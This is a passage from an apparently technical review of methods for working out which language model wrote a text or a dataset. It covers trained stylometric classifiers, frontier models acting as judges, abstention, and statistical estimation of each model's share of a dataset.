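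The classifier needed a lot of text to identify the source model. Sun and colleagues trained it on 10,000 answers per model, and accuracy kept rising until about that number. Longer texts also helped, up to about 256 tokens. For chat models, the first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, because the models open their answers so differently. An auditor can't rely on that clue, since people who paste a chatbot's answer somewhere often drop the opening.

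Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined hand-picked style features with a fine-tuned network in *Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics*. One part of their classifier measures features such as sentence length, the ratio of nouns and verbs, and the depth of the grammatical structure. It also has another language model rewrite the text and measures how much the text changes, on the theory that machine-written prose changes less. The other part is RoBERTa, an older pretrained language model, and a final layer weighs the two parts against each other. When choosing among six models and human writers, the classifier scored about two points higher than the best earlier method on two datasets and slightly lower on a third. The style features helped most when data was scarce. With only 839 training samples, the classifier was right about 90% of the time, roughly 13 to 19 points ahead of two of its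 rivals.

Ko and colleagues' method, ATLAS, adapts the open model Qwen2.5-7B separately to the text of each candidate family, much as Stropkay and colleagues trained a separate model on each novelist. For each token in a disputed text, ATLAS gives every family a score of up to 1, with 1 going to the family whose adapted model assigned that token the highest probability. It then averages each family's scores over the text. Capping the scores keeps a few odd tokens from deciding the result. The cap made little difference on familiar text but added between four and five points on text from newer versions of the models.

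### New prompts, versions and languages

Even if no prompt appears in both the training and test sets, the test prompts are still similar in kind to the training prompts. Real disputed text may come from quite different requests, so the auditor should also test on new kinds of prompt. Modarres and colleagues drew their prompts from four collections, two of them from the same source, and trained on three collections at a time and tested on the fourth. Accuracy was 84.2% and 81.4% on the two related collections, and 68.6% and 67.9% on the other two.

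One of those two collections contained five types of task, with 40 prompts for each. The classifier was right on 95.3% of arguments and advice, 87.8% of creative writing and 84.7% of explanations. It did much worse on the two tasks where the model has to keep someone else's content and so has fewer choices of its own to make. It was right on 35.9% of rewrites of a given passage and 39.4% of texts that combined several given notes.

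*Beyond Via* (2026) reports that a classifier could tell two models' polished versions of academic abstracts apart about 80–90% of the time, but with four models it was right only about 60% of the time. Fu and colleagues' classifier also struggled on a question-answering dataset in which the models' answers closely resembled each other. Its macro F1 was only 49.9%, though it still beat every competing method.

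This is a serious limit for anyone auditing training data, because developers often use models to clean up and rephrase existing text, and classifiers do worst on rewritten text. Accuracy also varied between models, which the averages don't show. On the note-combining task, the classifier recognised all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts and 36 of Llama 4 Maverick's, but only six of GPT-4.1's. Claude and Llama may keep more of their own style, or the classifier may tend to label doubtful texts as Claude or Llama. In the second case, a verdict of "Claude" would be less reliable than the perfect score suggests. To find out, an auditor needs a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the classifier attributed each model's texts to each candidate.

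Using one dataset, Ko and colleagues trained on news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews, and tested on patents and answers to technical questions. They also tested on newer versions of the models, and on both changes at once. They ran Sun and colleagues' method as well as their own. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Test text | Method of Sun and colleagues | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
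| Same kinds of text, same versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Newer model versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both changes | 65.3% | 74.3% |

The two methods look equally good in the first row, which doesn't show the difference between them. Changing the model version hurt performance much more than changing the text. This makes sense if post-training shapes much of a model's style, because a company redoes post-training for each release. Kikteva, Romazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Show Me How You Reason and I'll Tell You Who You Are*, looked for a more stable signal in the structure of a text's arguments, meaning which claims support which others. Their classifier beat a conventional one by up to 19 points on text from unseen versions.

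Performance can fall further on new kinds of text than Ko and colleagues' second row suggests. When Lu and colleagues trained on news and tested on essays, their classifier's macro F1 fell to 0.71. The next best method scored 0.67, and two others scored below 0.47. The two studies' results may differ partly because Ko and colleagues trained on four kinds of writing and about 150,000 texts, while Lu and colleagues trained on one kind and at most a few thousand texts. A classifier trained on several kinds of text is probably less likely to mistake features of a genre for features of a model's style.

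Accuracy falls most when a classifier is tested in a different language from the one it was trained in. Modarres and colleagues translated their prompts and trained a new classifier for each language, getting 86.4% in Persian and 83.6% in Chinese, slightly better than in English. But when they trained in one language and tested in another, accuracy with the combined features ranged from 19.7% (Persian to English) to 39.0% (English to Chinese). They had to leave out the word and character features, which were the best ones in English, because Persian and Chinese use different scripts. The grammar features also transferred poorly, and the tagger was built for English.

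In *MultiGhostBench*, Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with whole books. They had five models write 928 books in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words. Despite the books' length, classifiers based on word sequences scored close to zero for most pairs of training and test languages. These scores fall below chance partly because Greco and colleagues let every method abstain when its confidence was low, and counted each abstention on a known model's book as a miss. A pretrained multilingual network transferred best, but its performance varied with the pair of languages. So an auditor should train on text in the language of the dispute, which is easy enough to get when the candidates are multilingual chatbots.

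### Telling related models apart

Eight models from eight families are fairly easy to tell apart. An auditor may instead need to know which version of a model wrote a text, for example to test an accusation that names a specific version. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of related models, using all the features and the same prompts. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

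| Pair | Relationship | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | Same release, different sizes | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Different generations | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B | Same release, different sizes | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Same release, different sizes | 79.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Different generations and sizes | 82.9% |
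| Mistral Small 3 and Mistral Small 3.2 | Successive versions, same size | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | Teacher and student | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | Teacher and student | 77.9% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | Teacher and student | 99.6% |

The results for the other Llama pairs fell between the two in the table. Models of different sizes from the same release were generally hard to tell apart, and at 61% accuracy a single text would be weak evidence of which model wrote it. But a shared family name doesn't reliably predict how hard two models are to tell apart. The classifier hardly ever confused the two Mistral Small models, which have the same size and nearly the same name.

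In all three teacher–student pairs, a student trained on its teacher's outputs was at least as easy to tell from the teacher as many merely related models are from each other, and in one pair the two could almost always be told apart. This doesn't show that the teacher left no trace, because a classifier trained on only two models learns the features that separate them, not the ones they share. A student could be easy to tell from its teacher and still resemble it more than any other model. To find the teacher, an auditor has to test which of several candidates the student resembles most, which a two-way classifier can't do. The students may also have gone through other training besides distillation, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects.

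Modarres and colleagues also looked for the smallest change that a classifier can detect. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on maths problems with LoRA and then applied the weight update at partial strength:

$$W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

where $W_0$ is the original weights, $\Delta W$ is the learned update, and $\alpha$ took eight values from 0 to 1. Using word and character features, a classifier separated the adapted Llama models from the original 60.2% of the time on average, and the Qwen models 70.5% of the time. The separation grew as $\alpha$ increased. But when it compared each version with the one just before it, accuracy was 51.5% for Llama and 56.5% for Qwen. Each comparison covered about 1,600 answers, so a single score within two or three points of 50% could easily be luck.

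If a company fine-tunes an open model lightly, an auditor might detect the change but would struggle to say which of several successive versions wrote a text. This matters for the accusations about distillation, which depend on exact versions. An auditor may be able to identify Claude quite reliably from style and still be unable to tell two of its releases apart.

### Program code

Classifiers can identify which model wrote a piece of code, even though a program has to compile and do its job, which may leave less room for style than prose does. Code is a large part of what people ask models to write, and of what a distiller would want to collect. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Cherif et al., 2025) tested this on 32,000 C programs by eight models. The best classifier, built on a network pretrained on code, told GPT-4o from GPT-4.1 97.6% of the time and picked the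 right model out of five from different companies 95.4% of the time.

Comments, the notes that programmers leave for human readers, were the strongest clue. Asked for a program that prints one line, GPT-4o added comments explaining the steps and GPT-4.1 added none. Measures of program structure, such as the depth of nested loops, barely mattered in the two-model test. Removing the comments from all the programs lowered one network's accuracy on the five-model task from 92.7% to 85.5%, still far above the 20% expected from guessing. Much of the fingerprint in code is therefore in the English comments, which a distiller could delete with a simple script.

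These figures may be somewhat too high. The team made their 4,000 tasks by filling in blanks in 300 templates, such as sorting an array of a given size, which gives about 13 tasks per template. They used 80% of the programs for training and 20% for testing, and they don't describe keeping all programs from a template in the same set. They also removed only exact duplicates, so the classifier may have trained on one model's solution for an array of 40 numbers and been tested on the same model's solution for an array of 60.

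The team checked their classifier on programs from new prompts, and it correctly named GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 99% and 100% confidence. But they don't report how many programs they checked, and confidence on a few examples can't replace an accuracy figure. Holding out whole templates for the test set would better test whether the classifier works on new prompts.

### Why accuracies from different candidate pools can't be compared

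Sun and colleagues report 97.1% accuracy, Bisztray and colleagues 95.4% and Modarres and colleagues 81.4%. Ranking the methods by these figures would mean very little, because each figure depends on the candidate models and the test as much as on the method.

The simplest difference is the number of candidates. A classifier that guesses among two models is right half the time, and one that guesses among eight is right an eighth of the time. If $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, then

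$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

gives the share of the possible improvement over guessing that the classifier achieved. For the eight families, 81.4% becomes 0.79. For Llama 3.1 70B against Llama 4 Maverick, 72.1% becomes 0.44. The raw figures look fairly close, but the classifier did much better on the eight families.

This correction doesn't account for how alike the candidates are. Sun and colleagues used one method on five chat models from different companies and on four sizes of Qwen2.5. It scored 97.1% on the first pool and 59.8% on the second, or 0.96 and 0.46 after the correction. Adding closely related models to a pool can therefore lower accuracy by making the task harder, even if the classifier is no worse. Suppose the auditor replaced each of the eight models with two models from its family. If the classifier still picked the right family 81.4% of the time, and then the right sibling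 70% of the time, it would name the exact model only about 57% of the time.

The amount of training text and the choice of test also affect the results. Sun and colleagues trained on 10,000 answers per model and tested on prompts from the same collection, while Modarres and colleagues trained on about 640 per model and mixed several collections. Some of the 16-point gap between their results must come from these differences, so the gap is a poor measure of how much better a fine-tuned network is than logistic regression.

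Comparisons within one pool of models are more trustworthy, but their results don't always carry over to another pool. On Ko and colleagues' dataset, Sun and colleagues' method matched the other fine-tuned classifiers almost exactly. On OpenTuringBench, which uses seven open models, it scored 89.9% on familiar text, while four other methods scored about 99.8%. An auditor who needs an accuracy figure for a particular dispute has to measure it on the models that could plausibly be involved, using texts of the same kind, length and language as the disputed ones.

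## Asking a frontier model who wrote a text, with no list of candidates

An auditor often doesn't know which models could plausibly have written a text from the open web, so attribution is open-set. A classifier that always picks a candidate will attribute text from a model outside its pool to one of the models in it.

A high probability doesn't rule out an author outside the candidate list, because softmax compares the candidates' scores only with one another. If a classifier scores a text 5 for Claude, 1 for GPT and 0 for Gemini, softmax gives Claude a probability of 97.6%. A text by an unknown model that resembles none of the three might score −5, −9 and −10, and Claude would still get 97.6%, because the gaps between the scores are the same. The probability reflects only how much better Claude fits than the other two.

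An auditor can also ask a large language model who wrote a text without giving it a list of candidates. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, published 1 December 2026) is the largest test of this approach.

### The test and its results

The team collected texts by 34 models from 11 labs, with models dating from September 2024 to October 2026. Each model wrote stories, news articles and op-eds from the same 25 prompts per genre, which gave 2,542 texts with a median length of 1,376 tokens. Five frontier models then judged the texts one at a time. For each text, they had to name the developer, the model family and the specific version, without tools, web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. The prompt asked for a numbered list of observations with quotations from the text, followed by an answer and a confidence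 between 0 and 1.

| Judge | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right lab, texts from the other eight labs | Right lab, all texts | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

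Fable 5.2 named the wrong lab for only two of the 973 texts from the three big labs. Its results for the other eight labs varied widely. It recognized 92% of the texts by Mistral's one model and 57% of Moonshot's, but 5% of xAI's and 2% of MiniMax's. The judges' training data probably included much more text by the big three's models, though distillation by the smaller labs could also explain part of the gap.

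Sol correctly identified 82.7% of OpenAI's texts, but it answered "OpenAI" for 1,808 of the 2,542 texts. Only 13.7% of those answers were right, barely better than the 11.8% expected from picking texts at random. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named Anthropic or OpenAI for 99% of the texts and correctly identified none of DeepSeek's.

Fable 5.2 has a milder version of the same problem. It attributed nearly every Claude text to Anthropic, but only 51% of its "Anthropic" answers and 39% of its "OpenAI" answers were correct, because it also gave those names to many texts from smaller labs. When it named one of the eight smaller labs, it was right 79% of the time. An auditor therefore has more reason to trust Fable 5.2 when it names a smaller lab than when it names Anthropic or OpenAI.

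These percentages depend on the mix of texts. Fable 5.2 wrongly answered "Anthropic" 290 times in this test. With ten times as many Claude texts and the same number of other texts, about 91% of its "Anthropic" answers would have been right. An auditor rarely knows the mix in advance, so they can't treat the 99.8% in the table as the probability that a particular answer is correct.

Language affected accuracy much less than it did for the trained classifiers. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 49.1% of English op-eds and 47.4% of op-eds in seven other languages, including Japanese, Hindi and Bulgarian. Text length had little effect on its accuracy for the big three.

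All the judges were poor at naming the exact model. Fable 5.2 named it correctly for 64% of texts by the three oldest models, which came out before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026. The strongest judges usually named an older model from the same lab. This is consistent with judges only being able to name models that their training data discusses or quotes. The same study found a similar pattern for human writers. Opus 5.5 and Argon identified between 1% and 4% of texts by writers they had rated as unknown to them, and about 60% of texts by writers they had rated most familiar.

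A trained classifier has the advantage here, because an auditor can add samples of a new release to its pool.

### The traits behind the answers

Every judge had to explain its answers, so Desai and colleagues could work out what each one associates with each lab. The three strongest judges largely agreed.

| Lab | Wording and content | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hedged claims, aphorisms, gaps in the evidence pointed out instead of filled with invented detail | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last item in a list |
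| Anthropic | Dry wit, quiet endings, fair treatment of opposing views | Spaces around dashes |
| Google | Stacked adjectives, intensifiers, clichés, invented sources and quotations in news articles | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

An auditor can check the features a model cites against the text, which most neural classifiers don't allow. But the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer. Some also rely on formatting, which is easily lost. When Fable 5.2 attributed a story to Gemini 3 Flash, its explanation gave most weight to mixed apostrophes and stray spaces, and described the writing habits alone as compatible with several models. Fable 5.2 and Argon cited punctuation more than twice as often as Opus 5.5 did.

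### Kimi taken for Claude, Grok for GPT

The judges' mistakes on the smaller labs followed a pattern. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. They attributed to GPT most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models and MiniMax's two newest models. The table gives Fable 5.2's accuracy and the strong judges' most common answer, or Fable 5.2's own most common answer where it recognized the lab.

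| Model | Release (2026) | Fable 5.2 names the right lab | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January | 93.3% | Moonshot |
| Kimi K2.6 | April | 77.3% | Moonshot |
| Kimi K3 | July | 0% | Anthropic |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 0% | Anthropic |
| Qwen3.6 27B | April | 89.3% | Alibaba |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August | 1.3% | OpenAI |
| Qwen3.8 Max | September | 0% | OpenAI |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 5.3% | OpenAI |
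| MiniMax M2.5 | February | 7.0% | Anthropic |
| MiniMax M3 | June | 0% | OpenAI |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | October | 0% | OpenAI |

The Kimi and Qwen rows are the most informative because Fable 5.2 recognized earlier models from both labs but not their next releases. It rarely recognized any GLM or MiniMax model, and the test included only one Grok model, so for those labs there is no earlier success to compare with.

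### Inherited style or a familiar name

A judge might answer "Claude" for a text by Kimi K3 because K3 writes like Claude, perhaps after training on Claude's output. Or the judge might not recognize K3 and name a model it knows instead. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, before K3, GLM-5.3, the Qwen3.8 models and Grok 4.7 came out.

But a late release can't be the whole explanation. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon also came out after June, and Fable 5.2 still named the right lab for at least 97% of their texts. Those models evidently kept enough of their labs' styles to be recognized. If K3 had kept Moonshot's style, Fable 5.2 should have recognized it too.

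Desai and colleagues tested the two explanations by looking at the traits the judges cited. They split the judges' stated reasons into observations and had Opus 5.5 sort these into a common list of cues, without showing it which judge had made an observation or which lab the judge had named. A cue counted as a Claude trait if it was at least twice as frequent in observations pointing to Claude as in those pointing to other labs. A judge that was just defaulting to a familiar name should cite few such traits.

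For most open models that the judges took for Claude, they cited few of Claude's distinctive traits. The clearest example is Kimi K2, an older model. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed 88% and 93% of its texts to Claude while citing few of these traits. They also took K3 for Claude, but cited many more of them. All three strong judges noted the dry wit in both K3 and GLM-5.3. Opus 5.5 also noted endings that return to the opening, and Argon noted the spaced dashes. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 found several GPT traits, and almost no Claude ones, in Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and the two newest MiniMax models.

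In this test, the model gives the traits and the verdict in the same reply, so a model already inclined to answer "Claude" may pick out traits that support that answer. The team therefore also measured style without a language model, using Burrows's Delta on the 150 most common words plus 16 features of punctuation, sentence length and formatting. In a check of this method, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest in style to another model from its own lab in all three genres.

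The Delta scores mostly agreed with the judges. For each model from outside the big three, the team compared the share of its texts that the judges attributed to Claude with how much closer Delta placed it to Claude than to GPT. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Delta also reproduced MiniMax's switch, placing M2.5 nearest to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and M3 nearest to GPT-5.6 Sol on news and op-eds.

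The distances were small. Apart from Qwen3.8 27B, the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models were between 0.21 and 0.24 from their nearest model, while these labs' earlier releases were at least 0.27 away. For scale, the team split each model's texts into random halves, which were about 0.2 apart. Some of that 0.2 is noise, because each half is a small sample and the two halves answer different prompts, so the comparison probably makes the models look slightly more alike than they are.

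The newest models might also look like Claude or GPT only because recent models from several labs share a dense style. To check, the team estimated how much six measures of density, such as runs of stacked nouns, contributed to each feature, and subtracted that contribution. K3 and GLM-5.3 were still nearest to a Claude model in every genre, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still nearest to a GPT model. But K3's shift toward Claude shrank to 48% of its original size and GLM-5.3's to 71%, while the shifts toward GPT did not shrink.

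Together, these results are good evidence that K3 and GLM-5.3 write like Claude, and that the newest Qwen and MiniMax models write like GPT. They are weaker evidence of how these models came to write that way. The Claude and GPT verdicts fit many of the published distillation reports, but only loosely. Anthropic said that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through 3.7, yet Fable 5.2 attributed Qwen3.6 27B's text to Alibaba 89% of the time, and the judges attributed its successors' text to GPT. Alibaba may not have used the data for that particular model, or the training may have passed on Claude's reasoning without much of its prose style.

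An auditor can't tell from a single "Claude" verdict whether the model that wrote the text shares many of Claude's traits. Opus 5.5 gave that verdict to most texts by Kimi K2, which shows few of those traits, and to nearly all texts by K3, which shows many. The stated confidence might help to separate the two cases, but Desai and colleagues break accuracy down by confidence only for texts from the big three, where the auditor needs the least help.

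### Trained methods that can abstain

A system of trained classifiers can also return "unknown". *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025) describes one built at Copyleaks, a company that sells AI-text detection. It uses three classifiers with different architectures, trained to recognize Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and gives an answer only when all three agree. On 200,000 texts by those four families, the system abstained on 1.06% and had a false positive rate of 0.04%.

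Requiring three different classifiers to agree should reduce false positives because they should rarely make the same mistake. Their individual false positive rates were 0.52%, 0.22% and 0.78%. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly agree on a given family about once in eleven million texts. They actually did so about once in 2,500, so their mistakes were strongly related. Requiring unanimity still gave a false positive rate less than a quarter of that from a majority vote.

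Bitton and colleagues then tried the system on four models that it had never seen, using 13,000 prompts.

| Unseen model | Abstained | Attributed to OpenAI | Attributed to Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 100% | | |
| phi-4 | 99.3% | | |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 26% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.7% | 74.2% | |

The first two results are excellent. The last shows that the 0.04% false positive rate applies only to texts by the four known families. About three in four texts by R1 got a unanimous wrong answer. Bitton and colleagues think this shows that R1's style strongly resembles that of OpenAI's models. They may well be right, but a user who wanted to know who wrote one of those texts would have got the wrong name.

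In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested abstention more systematically. Their dataset, GhostWriteBench, contains 325 English books by ten models, averaging 49,000 words each. They trained each method on books by nine of the models and tested it on books by the tenth, where it should abstain, repeating this with each model held out.

They also proposed a new method, TRACE, which doesn't train a classifier at all. A small, old language model, GPT-2, reads a book and gives a probability to every possible next token. TRACE then computes the entropy at each position $i$, a measure of how uncertain GPT-2 is there:

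$$e_i = -\sum_{v} P_i(v)\log P_i(v)$$

where $P_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at that position. Entropy is low where only one word would fit and high where many would. TRACE pairs each position's entropy with the one before it, plots all the pairs on a square, and smooths the points into a 50-by-50 map of where they cluster. That map is the book's fingerprint. To attribute a new book, TRACE finds the known book with the most similar map, and abstains if even that one isn't similar enough.

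The scores below are macro F1, for models with plenty of training books. The older methods are a classifier that counts runs of characters and grammatical tags, and two fine-tuned neural networks.

| Method | Books by known models, familiar genres | Books by an unseen model |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram classifier | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| BERT-AA | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| TRACE (entropy) | 0.91 | 0.58 |

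TRACE gave up a little accuracy on known models and did best on unseen ones, but its score of 0.58 on unseen models is still poor. That score depended heavily on which model was missing. TRACE almost always abstained on books by DeepSeek's model and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring 0.99 and 0.98, but scored only 0.32 for Kimi K2 and 0.17 for Qwen3-Max. It abstained on all books by human authors it had never seen, while DeTeCtive scored 0.16.

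The older methods struggle partly because the threshold for abstaining is hard to choose. On a balanced mixture of known and unseen models, the n-gram classifier gave a known model's book a higher confidence score than an unseen model's about 90% of the time, compared with 92% for TRACE, so its scores were informative. But the best threshold on the tuning data was 0.40 for two of the three data splits and 0.75 for the third, and a threshold that unstable won't transfer reliably to new models.

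TRACE also needs about 10,000 tokens, roughly seven times the median length of the texts in Desai and colleagues' test, so an auditor couldn't use it on an ordinary article. Shetty and colleagues did not test TRACE on paraphrased text.

Abstention works best when an unknown model writes unlike every known one, as Grok-1 apparently did. It is least reliable when the unknown model closely resembles a known one, as in a dispute over distillation. When a frontier model names Claude, an auditor could treat the answer as a lead, collect fresh samples from other recent models that might fit, including K3 and GLM-5.3, and train a classifier to separate them from Claude. The models' Delta scores are close, which suggests this would be hard, but classifiers trained on samples from both student and teacher have separated some pairs almost perfectly.

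## Estimating which models wrote a whole dataset

A classifier too weak to identify the source of one text may still be good enough to identify the sources of a whole dataset. Estimating what share each source wrote is harder, because the developer may have rewritten some answers and filtered out others, and some sources may be missing from the candidate pool.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a classifier that chooses between models A and B is right 66% of the time, and one of the two models wrote all 25 texts in a batch. The auditor classifies each text and goes with the majority. If the classifier's errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

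$$\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.66^k\,0.34^{25-k} \approx 0.95$$

A classifier that misclassifies one text in three identifies the author of the batch correctly about 95% of the time. With 101 texts, it would get fewer than one batch in a thousand wrong.

The size of the majority also matters. Each label for A multiplies the odds in A's favour by 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94, and each label for B divides them by the same amount. If A and B were equally likely at the start, a split of 17 to 8 gives odds of about 390 to 1, while a split of 13 to 12 gives less than 2 to 1.

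This calculation treats every text as independent evidence, but answers to the same prompt are not independent. If a prompt asks for a formal list of pros and cons, A's answers may all look like B's, so a classifier that mislabels one will probably mislabel the others. Suppose the 25 texts are five answers to each of five prompts, and the classifier always gives the five answers to a prompt the same label. The auditor then has only five votes, and the majority is right 78% of the time.

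Most cases fall somewhere in between. Statisticians approximate the number of independent texts that a sample is worth as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of texts, $m$ is the number of answers per prompt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the classifier's errors on two answers to the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.5, the 25 texts are worth about eight. The same formula limits what an auditor can learn from a dataset that someone generated from a few templates. With 300 templates and a correlation of 0.1, even a million examples are worth at most 3,000 independent texts.

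Pooling also doesn't correct mistakes that the classifier makes consistently. The strongest judges that Desai and colleagues tested attributed almost every text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, so a vote over a thousand K3 texts would almost certainly give the wrong answer.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

When several models wrote a dataset, the auditor can't simply count the labels, because the classifier puts some of each model's texts in the wrong pile. Suppose the auditor tests the classifier on texts of known origin and finds that it labels 80% of A's texts and 15% of B's texts as A. In the disputed dataset, it labels 41% of the texts as A. If A wrote a share $p$ and B wrote the rest, then

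$$0.80p + 0.15(1-p) = 0.41$$

which gives $p = 0.40$. The raw count was nearly right here only by luck. If A had written nothing, the classifier would still have labelled 15% of the dataset as A, and if A had written everything, it would have labelled 80%. In general,

$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

where $r$ is the share of the dataset that the classifier labels as A, $s$ is the share of A's own texts that it labels as A, and $f$ is the share of B's texts that it labels as A.

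Dividing by $s - f$ magnifies errors. Suppose the auditor classified 1,000 texts from the dataset and measured $s$ and $f$ on 200 texts each. If the texts are independent, the 95% interval for A's share runs from about 33% to 47%. Classifying a million texts instead of 1,000 would narrow it only to about 34% to 46%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 calibration texts. So once the sample is reasonably large, adding calibration texts helps more than classifying more of the dataset.

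The equation also assumes that A and B wrote the whole dataset. Suppose a third model, C, writes so much like A that the classifier labels 80% of C's texts as A too. If B wrote 60% of the dataset, the classifier would still label 41% of it as A no matter how much of the other 40% came from A and how much from C. Classifying more texts wouldn't reveal the split, so the auditor can conclude only that A and any models that resemble it together wrote about 40%.

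*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) tested security researchers Insikt Group's attribution of an AI-driven propaganda campaign to models from Meta's Llama 3 family. The study had several models rewrite the campaign's texts, on the theory that a model changes machine-written text less than human text. All three suspected Llama models changed the propaganda less than they changed a comparison corpus, as the attribution would predict. But related Mistral models did too, so the result didn't single out Llama.

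The estimate will also be wrong if the dataset differs from the calibration texts. If the auditor measured the rates on news articles and the dataset contains tutorials, the classifier might label 25% of B's texts as A instead of 15%. A's true share would then be 29%, not the estimated 40%. Filtering can have a similar effect, because a developer who keeps only the answers that pass a quality check may discard many of those most typical of A. If the classifier recognized only 70% of A's remaining answers, A's true share would be 47%.

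With more than two candidates, the auditor uses the whole confusion matrix. For each label $j$,

$$r_j = \sum_k M_{jk}\,p_k$$

where $r_j$ is the share of the dataset with label $j$, $M_{jk}$ is the share of model $k$'s texts that get label $j$, and $p_k$ is the share of the dataset that model $k$ wrote. The auditor looks for the shares that come closest to the observed labels, requiring that none is negative and that they add up to one. If the classifier treats two models almost alike, very different splits between them fit the labels about equally well.

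### Estimating shares from word frequencies

An auditor can also estimate each model's share of a dataset without classifying individual texts. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025), which studies watermarked text, notes that a signal can be statistically detectable in a collection even when nobody can locate each instance.

The best-known method of this kind comes from *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024), which asked how much of the text in conference peer reviews came from ChatGPT. The researchers collected reviews from before ChatGPT's release and had a model write reviews in response to the same instructions. For every adjective, they then measured how often it appeared in a human sentence and in a machine-written one. Multiplying these rates over all the adjectives, present and absent, gives the probability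 $P(x)$ that a human would write sentence $x$ and the probability $Q(x)$ that the model would. If a share $\alpha$ of the $n$ sentences came from the model, the log-likelihood of the whole collection is

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big((1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big)$$

The estimate is the value of $\alpha$ that makes this largest. Each occurrence of an adjective like "meticulous" raises the estimate a little. That word became 35 times more likely to appear in a sentence of reviews for the ICLR conference after ChatGPT's release.

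Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures they had made, in which 0 to 25% of the text was machine-written. Its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth, even for conferences it had not learned from. The best rival detector, which classified texts one by one, had errors of up to 11.2 points. For real reviews from after ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of machine-written sentences ranged from 6.5% to 16.9%, depending on the conference. Correcting a review's grammar with ChatGPT barely affected the estimate, but expanding an outline into a full review did. The method therefore measures how much of the wording came from a model, rather than how many reviewers had a model write their whole review.

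Later studies used the method where its assumptions are less likely to hold. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) applied it to biomedical journal articles, using word rates that earlier researchers had measured on bioRxiv preprints. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) used it to estimate the machine-written share of individual papers and cited earlier tests in which the error was below 3.5%.

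Errors measured on matched text may not carry over to other fields and countries. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) applied the method to journal abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the correct estimate was zero. With one set of word rates for all of science, the estimates averaged 4.4%. They averaged 17% both in economics and management and in the arts, humanities and education, but below 1% in mathematics and physics. The average was 9% for abstracts from the United States and at most 1% for those from Russia. Some human writers evidently already favored the words that are common in the model's writing.

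Wu and Yao then measured word rates for each of 234 combinations of country and field. This cut the standard deviation of the estimates from 5.2 points to 1.6, but the average stayed between 4% and 5%. An estimate of 4% from this method is therefore not evidence that anyone used a model.

These studies estimate a single machine-written share. *Beyond Via* tried to divide that share among GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude models, using abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. Its classifier misclassified at least 20% of human abstracts as machine-written, so the researchers used word frequencies instead. They predicted how common each word would be without language models by extending its 2015–2021 trend. They also had the models rewrite 2,000 abstracts from 2022 and measured how each model changed the frequency of every word. They then looked for the mixture of human and rewritten text that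 best explained the frequencies in new abstracts.

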